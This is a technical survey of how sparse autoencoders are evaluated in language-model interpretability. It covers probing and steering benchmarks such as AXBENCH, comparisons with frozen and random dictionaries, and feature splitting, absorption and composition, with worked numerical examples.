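Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for a task that matters for safety, detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Others contained the text of a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count.

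The training set had 4,046 prompts. A separate test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that did not appear in the training set. The researchers expected a sparse probe to do well on the test set, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

An ordinary probe generalized better, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

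Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on prompts similar to the training data. On the new prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with one trained further on conversations. A reconstruction that is good enough for familiar text can therefore still lack information that a probe needs for unfamiliar text.

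Smith and colleagues suggest further explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor sparse probe. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Or its features may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, so that choosing among features doesn't stop the probe from relying on accidental patterns. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which have very different implications for SAEs.

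The comparison also had an unusual bias against the SAEs. By inspecting SAE features, the researchers had found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the ordinary probe benefited from the SAE features.

The team decided to give less priority to basic research on SAEs, while keeping them as one tool among others. Besides the harmful-intent study, it cited the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, failed attempts to remove knowledge from models with SAEs, and the steering results of Wu and colleagues. These results are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies. Those studies and the steering benchmark also relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so a weakness in that collection could have affected all three. The repetition on Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from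 another team, is a partial check.

### How AXBENCH compares methods

Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering on the same concepts, which they took from descriptions of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features. They used the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31, with 500 concepts per layer.

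Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positives by answering ordinary instructions with text that included the concept. The negatives were the Gemma model's normal answers. Each example cost under $0.00006, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent. The test set had about 72 examples per concept and also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

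The SAE's entry for each concept was the feature whose description had supplied that concept. Drawing the concepts from the SAE's own dictionary gives it an advantage only if the descriptions are accurate. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second entry, SAE-A, which uses the 144 training examples to pick the feature with the highest AUC. SAE-A uses labels only to choose among features that the SAE learned without them.

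The simplest supervised competitor is difference-in-means. It uses the same subtraction as the ranking rule for sparse probes, but applies it to the whole activation to create a new direction:

w = average activation on positives − average activation on negatives

Suppose the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2). Their difference is (3, −1), and scaling it to length 1 gives about (0.95, −0.32). To detect the concept, researchers take the dot product of this direction with a new activation. An activation of (4, 0) scores 3.8, while (1, 2) scores 0.3. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation, as they would with an SAE feature's decoder direction.

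Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which learns a single direction w for both detection and steering.

1. For each token, compute a reading aₜ = max(0, xₜ·w).
2. Average the k highest readings in the text. Call the result m.
3. Add m·w to the activation of every token.
4. Adjust w to make the example answer more probable, with a penalty on all the readings outside the top k.

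For example, if the readings are 0.5, 4, 2 and 0 and k is 2, then m is 3. The method adds 3w to every token, and the penalty applies to the remaining 0.5. Training this way pushes w to respond to a few tokens and to change the model's output in the intended way. Neither difference-in-means nor an SAE feature has such training for its effect on output.

The other entries include an ordinary linear probe, word counts, and a supervised steering vector, which learns only to make the positive answers more probable. PCA and linear artificial tomography (LAT) find the main direction of variation in the examples without learning to separate positives from negatives. For detection by prompt, a language model judges whether the concept is present. For steering by prompt, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put this instruction before the user's request.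 They also fine-tuned the model on the positive answers, either by adjusting all its parameters or by using LoRA or LoReFT, which train fewer parameters.

### The AXBENCH results

The table shows averages over the four layers. An LLM judge scored steering on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows the share of concepts on which each method outscored the SAE at steering, with ties counted as half.

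| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
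| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

Difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were best at detection, with no significant difference between them. The SAE feature with the matching description did much worse, and it fell further behind when positives were rare, as they usually are in real text. At layer 10 of the smaller model, adding 3,600 negatives lowered the SAE feature's F1 from 0.77 to 0.28, while difference-in-means fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

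However, SAE-A raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 on separate test examples, so a lucky choice on the training examples can't explain the gain. The dictionary evidently contained a good detector for most of the concepts, but it was often not the feature with the matching description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. The low score of 0.695 therefore reflects the descriptions at least as much as the features.

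The supervised methods' high scores also call for some caution. Simple word counts had an AUC of 0.914, so the test can't have required much understanding of the concepts. GPT-4o mini also wrote the positive training examples, while Gemma wrote the negatives. A supervised method could partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart, which an SAE feature could not do. The hard negatives limit this shortcut, since GPT-4o mini wrote those as well.

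Prompting scored highest in steering. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to over 1.07 on the larger one, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. ReFT-r1 came close at layer 10 of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 against 0.698, but fell to 0.401 at the later layer of the larger model. Difference-in-means scored modestly higher than the SAE, with a larger gap at the earlier layer of each model.

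Choosing features with labelled data greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, another sign that a good detector doesn't necessarily steer well. Later researchers have rerun the benchmark with other ways of choosing features and strengths, and the SAE's low score depends partly on those choices.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a result similar to AXBENCH's from CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. On Llama-3.1-8B, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on a combined measure of correct language and relevance when applied to raw activations, and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the SAE. But both used labelled data, so a lack of labels can't explain the SAE's lower score.

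### Whether a supervised method should win anyway

Most of these comparisons give the simpler method an obvious advantage. A supervised probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while an SAE is limited to whichever of its existing features comes closest. The SAE also loses some of the information in the activation. There is therefore little reason to expect an SAE feature to detect a named concept better than a method designed for that purpose, even if the feature is a faithful part of the model's own computation.

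The model's concept may also differ slightly from the one in the labels. Suppose a model's concept of a harmful request agrees with the dataset's labels 95% of the time. A perfect SAE would find that concept, and a probe that used this feature alone would disagree with the labels in 5% of cases. A supervised probe could combine the feature with other information to match the labels more closely, and would then score higher even though the SAE had found what it was meant to find.

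Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who helped to develop SHIFT, made a related objection to the DeepMind study. Marks would not expect sparse probes to generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. A fairer test would let a person use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this by having a language model decide which features were irrelevant and removing them, but the gains were small.

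Nanda replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. A slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts. Nanda was also pessimistic because several applications had failed and convincing successes had been hard to find.

The disagreement is partly about how often meaningful features should beat a supervised probe. Suppose they would win on 20% of tasks, and meaningless features on 2%. A win on one task would then multiply the odds that the features are meaningful by 10. A loss would reduce the odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82. If meaningful features would instead win on 80% of tasks, a loss would multiply the odds by about 0.20. Even with the 20% figure, five independent losses would reduce the odds to about 0.36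 of their original value, so a series of losses can be persuasive even if no single loss is decisive. But the published losses share models, SAEs and researchers, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

The defence has limits in the case of steering. In AXBENCH, the SAE feature scored higher than both the linear probe and the supervised steering vector, even though those methods used labelled examples. The best method, prompting, used none. It needed only the name of the concept, which is also what a person needs to look up an SAE feature by its description. A lack of labelled examples therefore doesn't explain why the SAE lost to prompting. That loss is strong evidence that a person who wants a model to mention a topic should ask it to, but weak evidence about whether the features are real, because a prompt works through everything the model has learned about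 following instructions, whereas steering changes one direction at one layer.

For practical work, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the concept is known, and trying directions computed from raw activations before training an SAE. They see a stronger case for SAEs when a researcher can reuse the same features for many questions, including questions nobody had in mind when training the dictionary.

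## The view that the tests cannot tell learned features from random ones

A good probing or steering score is evidence of learning only if a dictionary that has learned nothing would score badly, just as passing a French exam is good evidence of knowing French only if people who know no French usually fail. Comparing an SAE with an ordinary probe or a prompt shows which method is more useful, but not how well a dictionary could score without learning.

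Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with frozen dictionaries, in which some parts stay at or near random values. The frozen dictionaries scored about as well as the trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 in single-feature probing, 0.87 against 0.90 in automated interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing the others. They conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

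### Known features in artificial data

The researchers began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, to match the data. The researchers measured recovery by the cosine between each true direction and the closest decoder direction, which is 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the percentages below, a true direction counts as recovered if this cosine is above 0.8.

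| SAE design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

When feature frequencies varied, the most common features were active on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 7% of the features and another recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This makes sense because the training loss is an average, so a feature active on one in 100,000 activations hardly affects it.

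The low recovery rates may not carry over to real models, because this artificial problem is extremely crowded, with about 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so 20 active features together add interference of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to the reading of any other feature. An active feature has a reading of about 1, but around 40 of the 3,180 or so inactive features will also have readings above 1 by chance, which is twice the number of active features. Even an SAE with the right directions would have trouble identifying which features are present.

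*SynthSAEBench* uses a less crowded design, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The same calculation gives almost no false readings for this design. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that even this is as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since real features are correlated, but their argument leaves out the effect of crowding.

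They also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, which does include correlations. At an L0 of 20, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, so crowding can't be the only reason for poor recovery. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again scored close to the trained version.

### Three ways to freeze a dictionary

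For the main experiment, the researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens of activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They then trained three frozen versions on the same data in the same order:

- In the **frozen decoder**, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and the encoder learns as usual.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder directions keep their random values, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.
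- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, each decoder direction may move, but only as long as its cosine with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns as usual.

The researchers got the idea for the soft-frozen version from a normally trained SAE. After 5% of its training steps, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. This led the researchers to suspect that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction quality by slightly adjusting random directions.

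These are the averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design at an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

No single frozen dictionary matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 in probing but does badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL but only 0.66 in probing. The trained SAE's lead in probing grows to at least 0.05 when the probe uses five features instead of one.

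The researchers tested two SAE designs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, which gave 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on single-feature probing and in 20 on RAVEL. With only three runs per version, a comparison can easily miss a real difference. The probing test also used the five-dataset version from SAEBench, for which Chanin found that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the gap to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, so it is fair to call the scores close, but not equal.

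The RAVEL results at the other two layers add little evidence. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and an intervention that copies nothing would score 0.5, so the frozen dictionaries could hardly have scored much lower.

### What the frozen dictionaries had learned

All three frozen versions were trained on 500 million tokens, so none of them shows what a dictionary can do without training. Which part stayed random also matters, because probing depends only on the encoder.

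The frozen decoder is a weak control for probing because its encoder is learned. The researchers also drew its starting directions to follow the covariance of real activations, so they pointed more often along the directions in which activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly at random instead, its probing score was 0.67. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it scored 0.64, about the same as the best single coordinates of the residual stream in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. On this evidence, fixed random directions do no better than the model's own coordinates, and a trained SAE beats both.

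Interventions change the model's activation along the decoder directions, so the frozen decoder is the stricter control for them. It scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on RAVEL, depending on the L0 and the run, while the trained SAE scored at least 0.72. An SAE with entirely random weights scored about 0.29 in Chanin's tests. RAVEL therefore separates learned decoders from random ones.

That leaves the soft-frozen decoder as the main evidence that RAVEL can't detect learning, and a cosine of 0.8 allows more learning than it may seem to. If r is the random starting direction and u is a learned direction at right angles to it, the furthest the decoder direction can move is

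d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has length √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. The learned component can be as long as 0.6. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can bring a decoder direction about 30 times closer to a chosen target than chance would.

Several features can also share a learned component. If four active features all have the same u, their learned parts add up to a length of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Their random parts point in unrelated directions, so they add up to a length of only about √4 × 0.8 = 1.6. The learned part of the sum is therefore larger than the random part, even though it is smaller in each feature. RAVEL allows this pooling because its mask can copy many features at once.

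Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has less than a 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starts. A soft-frozen direction therefore almost certainly can't line up exactly with an arbitrary true feature, but the dictionary may still have learned something useful about that feature.

The results from their stricter settings are harder to dismiss. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned component can have a length of at most 0.31, yet the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Explained variance fell more, from 0.79 to 0.69. Good RAVEL scores evidently don't require individual decoder directions to match the model's own, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret individual features or steer with them.

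The tests did not include steering free text. Adding one fully frozen decoder direction to an activation would amount to steering with a random vector, the usual control. Probably few such directions would make a model write fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge. A soft-frozen direction might work better, but the published scores don't measure this.

### Choosing the best of many features

A frozen encoder still scores 0.64 in probing, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. SAEBench already tests the chosen feature on new text, but explaining why this doesn't help requires distinguishing two kinds of chance.

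Suppose first that all 73,728 features are noise, unrelated to the text. With 50 balanced training passages, the best feature will classify about 80% of them correctly by chance. Its accuracy will fall to 50% on held-out passages, which shows that the training result was luck. A large training set also nearly removes the problem, since the best feature would classify only about 53% of SAEBench's 4,000 training passages correctly.

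Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, measured this kind of luck in real models. They picked random sets of 50 tokens with no shared meaning and looked for the one coordinate whose sign best separated each set from the rest of the vocabulary. The highest scores were 0.63 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. They chose each coordinate using the same tokens they scored it on, so these scores would not hold up on new tokens.

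A random direction in a language model's activation space is different, because the activations it reads aren't noise. Imagine that French and English passages lie 10 units apart along one direction, while the passages within each language vary by about 1 unit in every direction. A probe along the right direction would almost never make a mistake. A random direction gets a small share of the same difference, equal to its cosine with the right one:

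| Direction | Cosine with the right direction | Distance between the classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction | 1 | 10 | nearly 100% |
| Typical random direction | 0.02 | 0.2 | 54% |
| Best of 73,728 random directions | about 0.09 | 0.9 | 67% |

The 67% will hold up on new text because the best direction, though random, does point slightly towards French. The figures are only illustrative, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but 67% is not far from what the frozen encoder scored. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that neurons chosen entirely at random held substantial information about many concepts when tested on new text.

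Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a single-feature score. The trained SAE scores 0.72, which is 0.22 above guessing. The frozen encoder achieves 0.14 of that gain, about 60%, without learning any encoder directions. The remaining 0.08 is better evidence of what the encoder learned than the full 0.22.

In this example, enlarging the dictionary from 16,000 random directions to 524,000 would raise the best accuracy only from about 66% to 69%. A bigger dictionary gives more chances of a close match, but a close match remains extremely unlikely in so many dimensions.

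The advantage of learned features may also be larger on harder tasks. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, compared SAE features with a dictionary of random directions, keeping the 24 largest activations per token in both. The SAE features scored higher when the probe used the same number of features from each.

### A dictionary without training

Nalagatla and colleagues also built a dictionary without training an SAE or running any text through the model. They started from the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. They kept only the sign of each number and grouped tokens with similar sign patterns. Each group became one feature, for which they recorded the coordinates where the tokens' signs agreed.

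The feature's value is the share of those coordinates on which an activation's sign matches the feature's sign. If a feature's signs on three coordinates are plus, minus and plus, and the activation's are plus, minus and minus, the feature's value is 2/3. The actual features use dozens of coordinates or more.

They compared 16,000 of these features with an SAE of about the same width for Gemma 3 4B, using four of SAEBench's eight probing datasets.

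| Features in the probe | Trained SAE | Dictionary from signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

The SAE's best single features were clearly better than the best single signs, but the gap disappeared as the probe used more features. At an earlier layer, the two dictionaries scored about the same even with one feature (k = 1), at 0.797 for the SAE and 0.795 for the signs. The single-feature gap also depended on how the researchers centred the activations before reading the signs. On two of the datasets, the gap fell from 0.059 to 0.018 when they subtracted an average taken from running text instead of isolated tokens.

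The new dictionary required no training, but the signs come from the language model's learned weights, so this result is not another success of random features. When Nalagatla and colleagues applied the method to three models with random weights, they could detect at most 11 of 175 concepts, compared with nearly all of them in trained models. A high probing score can therefore depend on what the language model learned without requiring a trained SAE.

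The same features failed at upward steering. Forcing an activation's signs to match a concept's pattern did not make the model more likely to produce the concept. Upward steering required a second set of signs, almost unrelated to the first, and with those the concept appeared in fluent text 60% to 77% of the time. A dictionary can thus come close to an SAE in probing even if turning up its features does not make the model more likely to produce the corresponding concepts.

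### SAEs for language models with random weights

Another version of the check randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the models in three ways. First, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Second, they replaced the other weights in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Third, they used the models' saved weights from before training.

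They ran automated interpretability on 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The descriptions' scores did fall almost to chance in one control, when the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. This suggests that the descriptions score well only when the input is consistent, even if the model hasn't learned to process it.

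A likely reason is that text is sparse before any model processes it, since most words are absent from most passages. If an input is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE can then find features for individual words even though the model computes nothing interesting. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser. They don't claim to know which effect matters more.

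Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the features of trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In randomised models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature for the word "bank" can be described very well, so automated interpretability scores it as highly as a feature for financial trouble.

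Heap and colleagues compared SAEs on reconstruction and automated interpretability, not on probing or steering, and they don't conclude that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn. Karvonen and colleagues tested probing with a randomised Pythia-1B as a control, and SAEs for the trained model scored much higher. This suggests that probing is better at telling learned features from random ones, so the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against automated interpretability.

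### Whether better learning raises the scores

Random dictionaries could score high on a test that still gives better dictionaries higher scores. Researchers can check this with artificial data, where the true features are known, by comparing each dictionary's score with how well it recovers those features.

Chanin also compared probing accuracy with recovery for concepts that combined two or three of the true features. The rank correlation for these concepts rose from 0.48 at k = 1 to 0.87 at k = 16. For concepts that matched one true feature, it fell from 0.70 to 0.49, and nearly all the SAEs scored close to the maximum at k = 16. Probing accuracy is therefore informative about recovery among trained SAEs, as long as the task isn't too easy.

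Reconstruction can mislead even when it is used only to rank SAEs. SynthSAEBench includes matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction of the five designs but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. Their probing scores were also poor, so in this case probing correctly indicated the poor recovery.

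BeFOND, a decomposition by Vafaii and colleagues, scored highest on probing and RAVEL and also recovered the known features of SynthSAEBench more accurately than standard SAEs. If the two tests couldn't detect learning, we would have little reason to expect a better learning method to raise both scores. BeFOND's scores also kept rising with width while those of standard SAEs largely levelled off, so the number of features alone doesn't explain the gains.

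More training of an ordinary SAE is harder to detect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE design whose single-feature accuracy stayed flat up to 50 million training tokens scored no higher with 500 million (0.684). Its RAVEL score stayed at 0.49 throughout, which shows little because copying nothing scores 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current evaluation, not SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train all three frozen versions, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap on each test separately. For probing, the most informative gap is the one to the version with a frozen encoder, which was 0.08 for the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B. For interventions, it is the one to the version with a frozen decoder, which was 0.17 for the same SAE.

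## Disputed point: whether a feature that misses a concept is a bad feature

If the best single feature for punctuation is active on only half of the punctuation marks in a test set, the dictionary may be poor, or the feature may detect commas perfectly while other features detect full stops and question marks. Sparse probing gives the same low score in both cases because it compares the features with labels that people chose without looking at the dictionary. Researchers disagree about how often the labels are the problem and whether a model has one right set of features.

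### Splitting

In splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses punctuation as an example. Suppose a text contains 500 commas, 400 full stops and 100 question marks. A broad punctuation feature detects all 1,000 and has an F1 of 1. In the wider dictionary, the best single feature is the one for commas, with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A probe that uses three features has an F1 of 1 again.

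Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a real case of feature splitting in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features. One feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe for "starts with L" improved clearly when it could use both features instead of one, while a probe for "starts with N" hardly changed when given a second feature. The researchers count an F1 increase of more than 0.03 as a split. They don't consider splits like this a serious problem, because both features are easy to find and either version of the concept might be useful. A split would be more serious if the model's behaviour depended on the broad category and the dictionary no longer had a feature for it.

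### Absorption

Absorption, where a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's examples, is harder to notice, because the general feature stays in the dictionary and seems to work. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that is active on 95% of tokens starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. On 1,000 such tokens, the numbers are:

- recall = 950 / (950 + 50) = 0.95
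- F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.95 / (1 + 0.95) = 0.97, if the feature has no false positives

The feature would therefore get an excellent probe score. But if all 50 misses are the word "short", the feature's recall on that word is 0. Larger gaps lower the score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a case where the main feature is active on 7 of 10 tokens and other features cover the remaining three, so recall is 0.70 and F1 is at most 0.82.

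The sparsity penalty rewards absorption whenever one concept implies another. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is s + h, and an SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

| Features used on "short" | Activation values | Number active | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and h separately | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2λ |
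| One feature along s + h | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41λ |

The combined feature lowers the sparsity penalty and adds no reconstruction error, because "short" always starts with S. The "starts with S" feature still handles other words, but it has to be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include the "starts with S" direction twice. In a TopK SAE, which has no penalty term, absorption frees one of the K places for another feature.

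Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then changed one feature, present in 5% of activations, so that it occurred only together with another, present in 25%. The SAE's feature for the more common one stopped responding when both were present, which gives it a recall of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. The SAE had enough features for a perfect solution, but training produced a different one.

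In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers studied a feature for "starts with S" that had an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", but a feature for that word was active. Compared with the "starts with S" feature, the "short" feature's direction had about a fifth as much in common with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation value was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of that direction. The researchers then asked the model for the word's first letter. Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

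The model used a "starts with S" direction to spell "short", but the feature that appeared to represent that direction was inactive. This is good evidence that the problem was in the dictionary and not the label.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Raising L0 did not solve the problem, since first-letter features then tended to gain recall but lose precision. The researchers think they underestimated absorption, because they counted a case only when the main features were inactive and a single other feature had a much larger effect than the rest.

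A strong sparsity penalty can also remove the specific features instead. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a general concept such as fruit with k specific ones, such as apple, banana and pear, present together. It finds that using only the general feature is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

where α is the size of what distinguishes each specific concept from the general one. The formula follows from a simple comparison. Leaving out the specific features adds kα² to the error, but reduces the number of active features from k to 1. With three fruits and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, a probe for "banana" might find only a feature for fruit, with high recall and low precision.

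### Composition

A single feature can also stand for a conjunction of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with objects that are red, green or blue and are circles, squares or triangles. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two are active on each object. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and only one is active on each object. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even though colour and shape are independent.

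If all nine combinations are equally common, each dictionary does well on its own kind of label:

| Dictionary | Best F1 for "blue" at k = 1 | Best F1 for "blue square" at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate features | 1 | 0.50 |
| Nine combined features | 0.50 | 1 |

The scores alone don't show which dictionary is closer to the model. A researcher would have to know whether the model computes colour and shape separately.

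To look for composition in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature out of five. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

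The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. The parts it found resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which supports the idea that features in wide dictionaries are partly combinations of features in narrower ones.

Wider dictionaries also contain new information. Leask and colleagues added features from larger GPT-2 SAEs to smaller ones, one at a time. They took an improved reconstruction to mean that the smaller SAE had been missing the feature's information, and a worse one to mean that it already represented that information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768.

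A wider dictionary can therefore raise a probing score by adding a missing concept, or lower it by dividing or combining existing ones. Leask and colleagues ran single-feature probes on eight datasets, using GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, and described the relationship between size and accuracy as "complex and dataset dependent". If the score on one dataset falls as the dictionary grows, that is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has become worse.

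### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts may not fit a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 SAE features represented the days of the week as a cycle. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle. A feature that points towards Monday has a value of 1 on Monday and 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so its value can't distinguish those two. A second direction at right angles to the first has a value of 0.78 on Tuesday and −0.78 on Sunday. Two numbers are needed to specify a day's position on the circle, and any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would work equally well. Two SAEs might therefore learn different pairs without either being wrong.

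### Whether there is one right set of features

If a model is built from one true set of features, a good enough dictionary should find it, and a human label that matched none of the dictionary's features would not be one of the model's concepts. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They conclude that no single SAE width provides a canonical set, and recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

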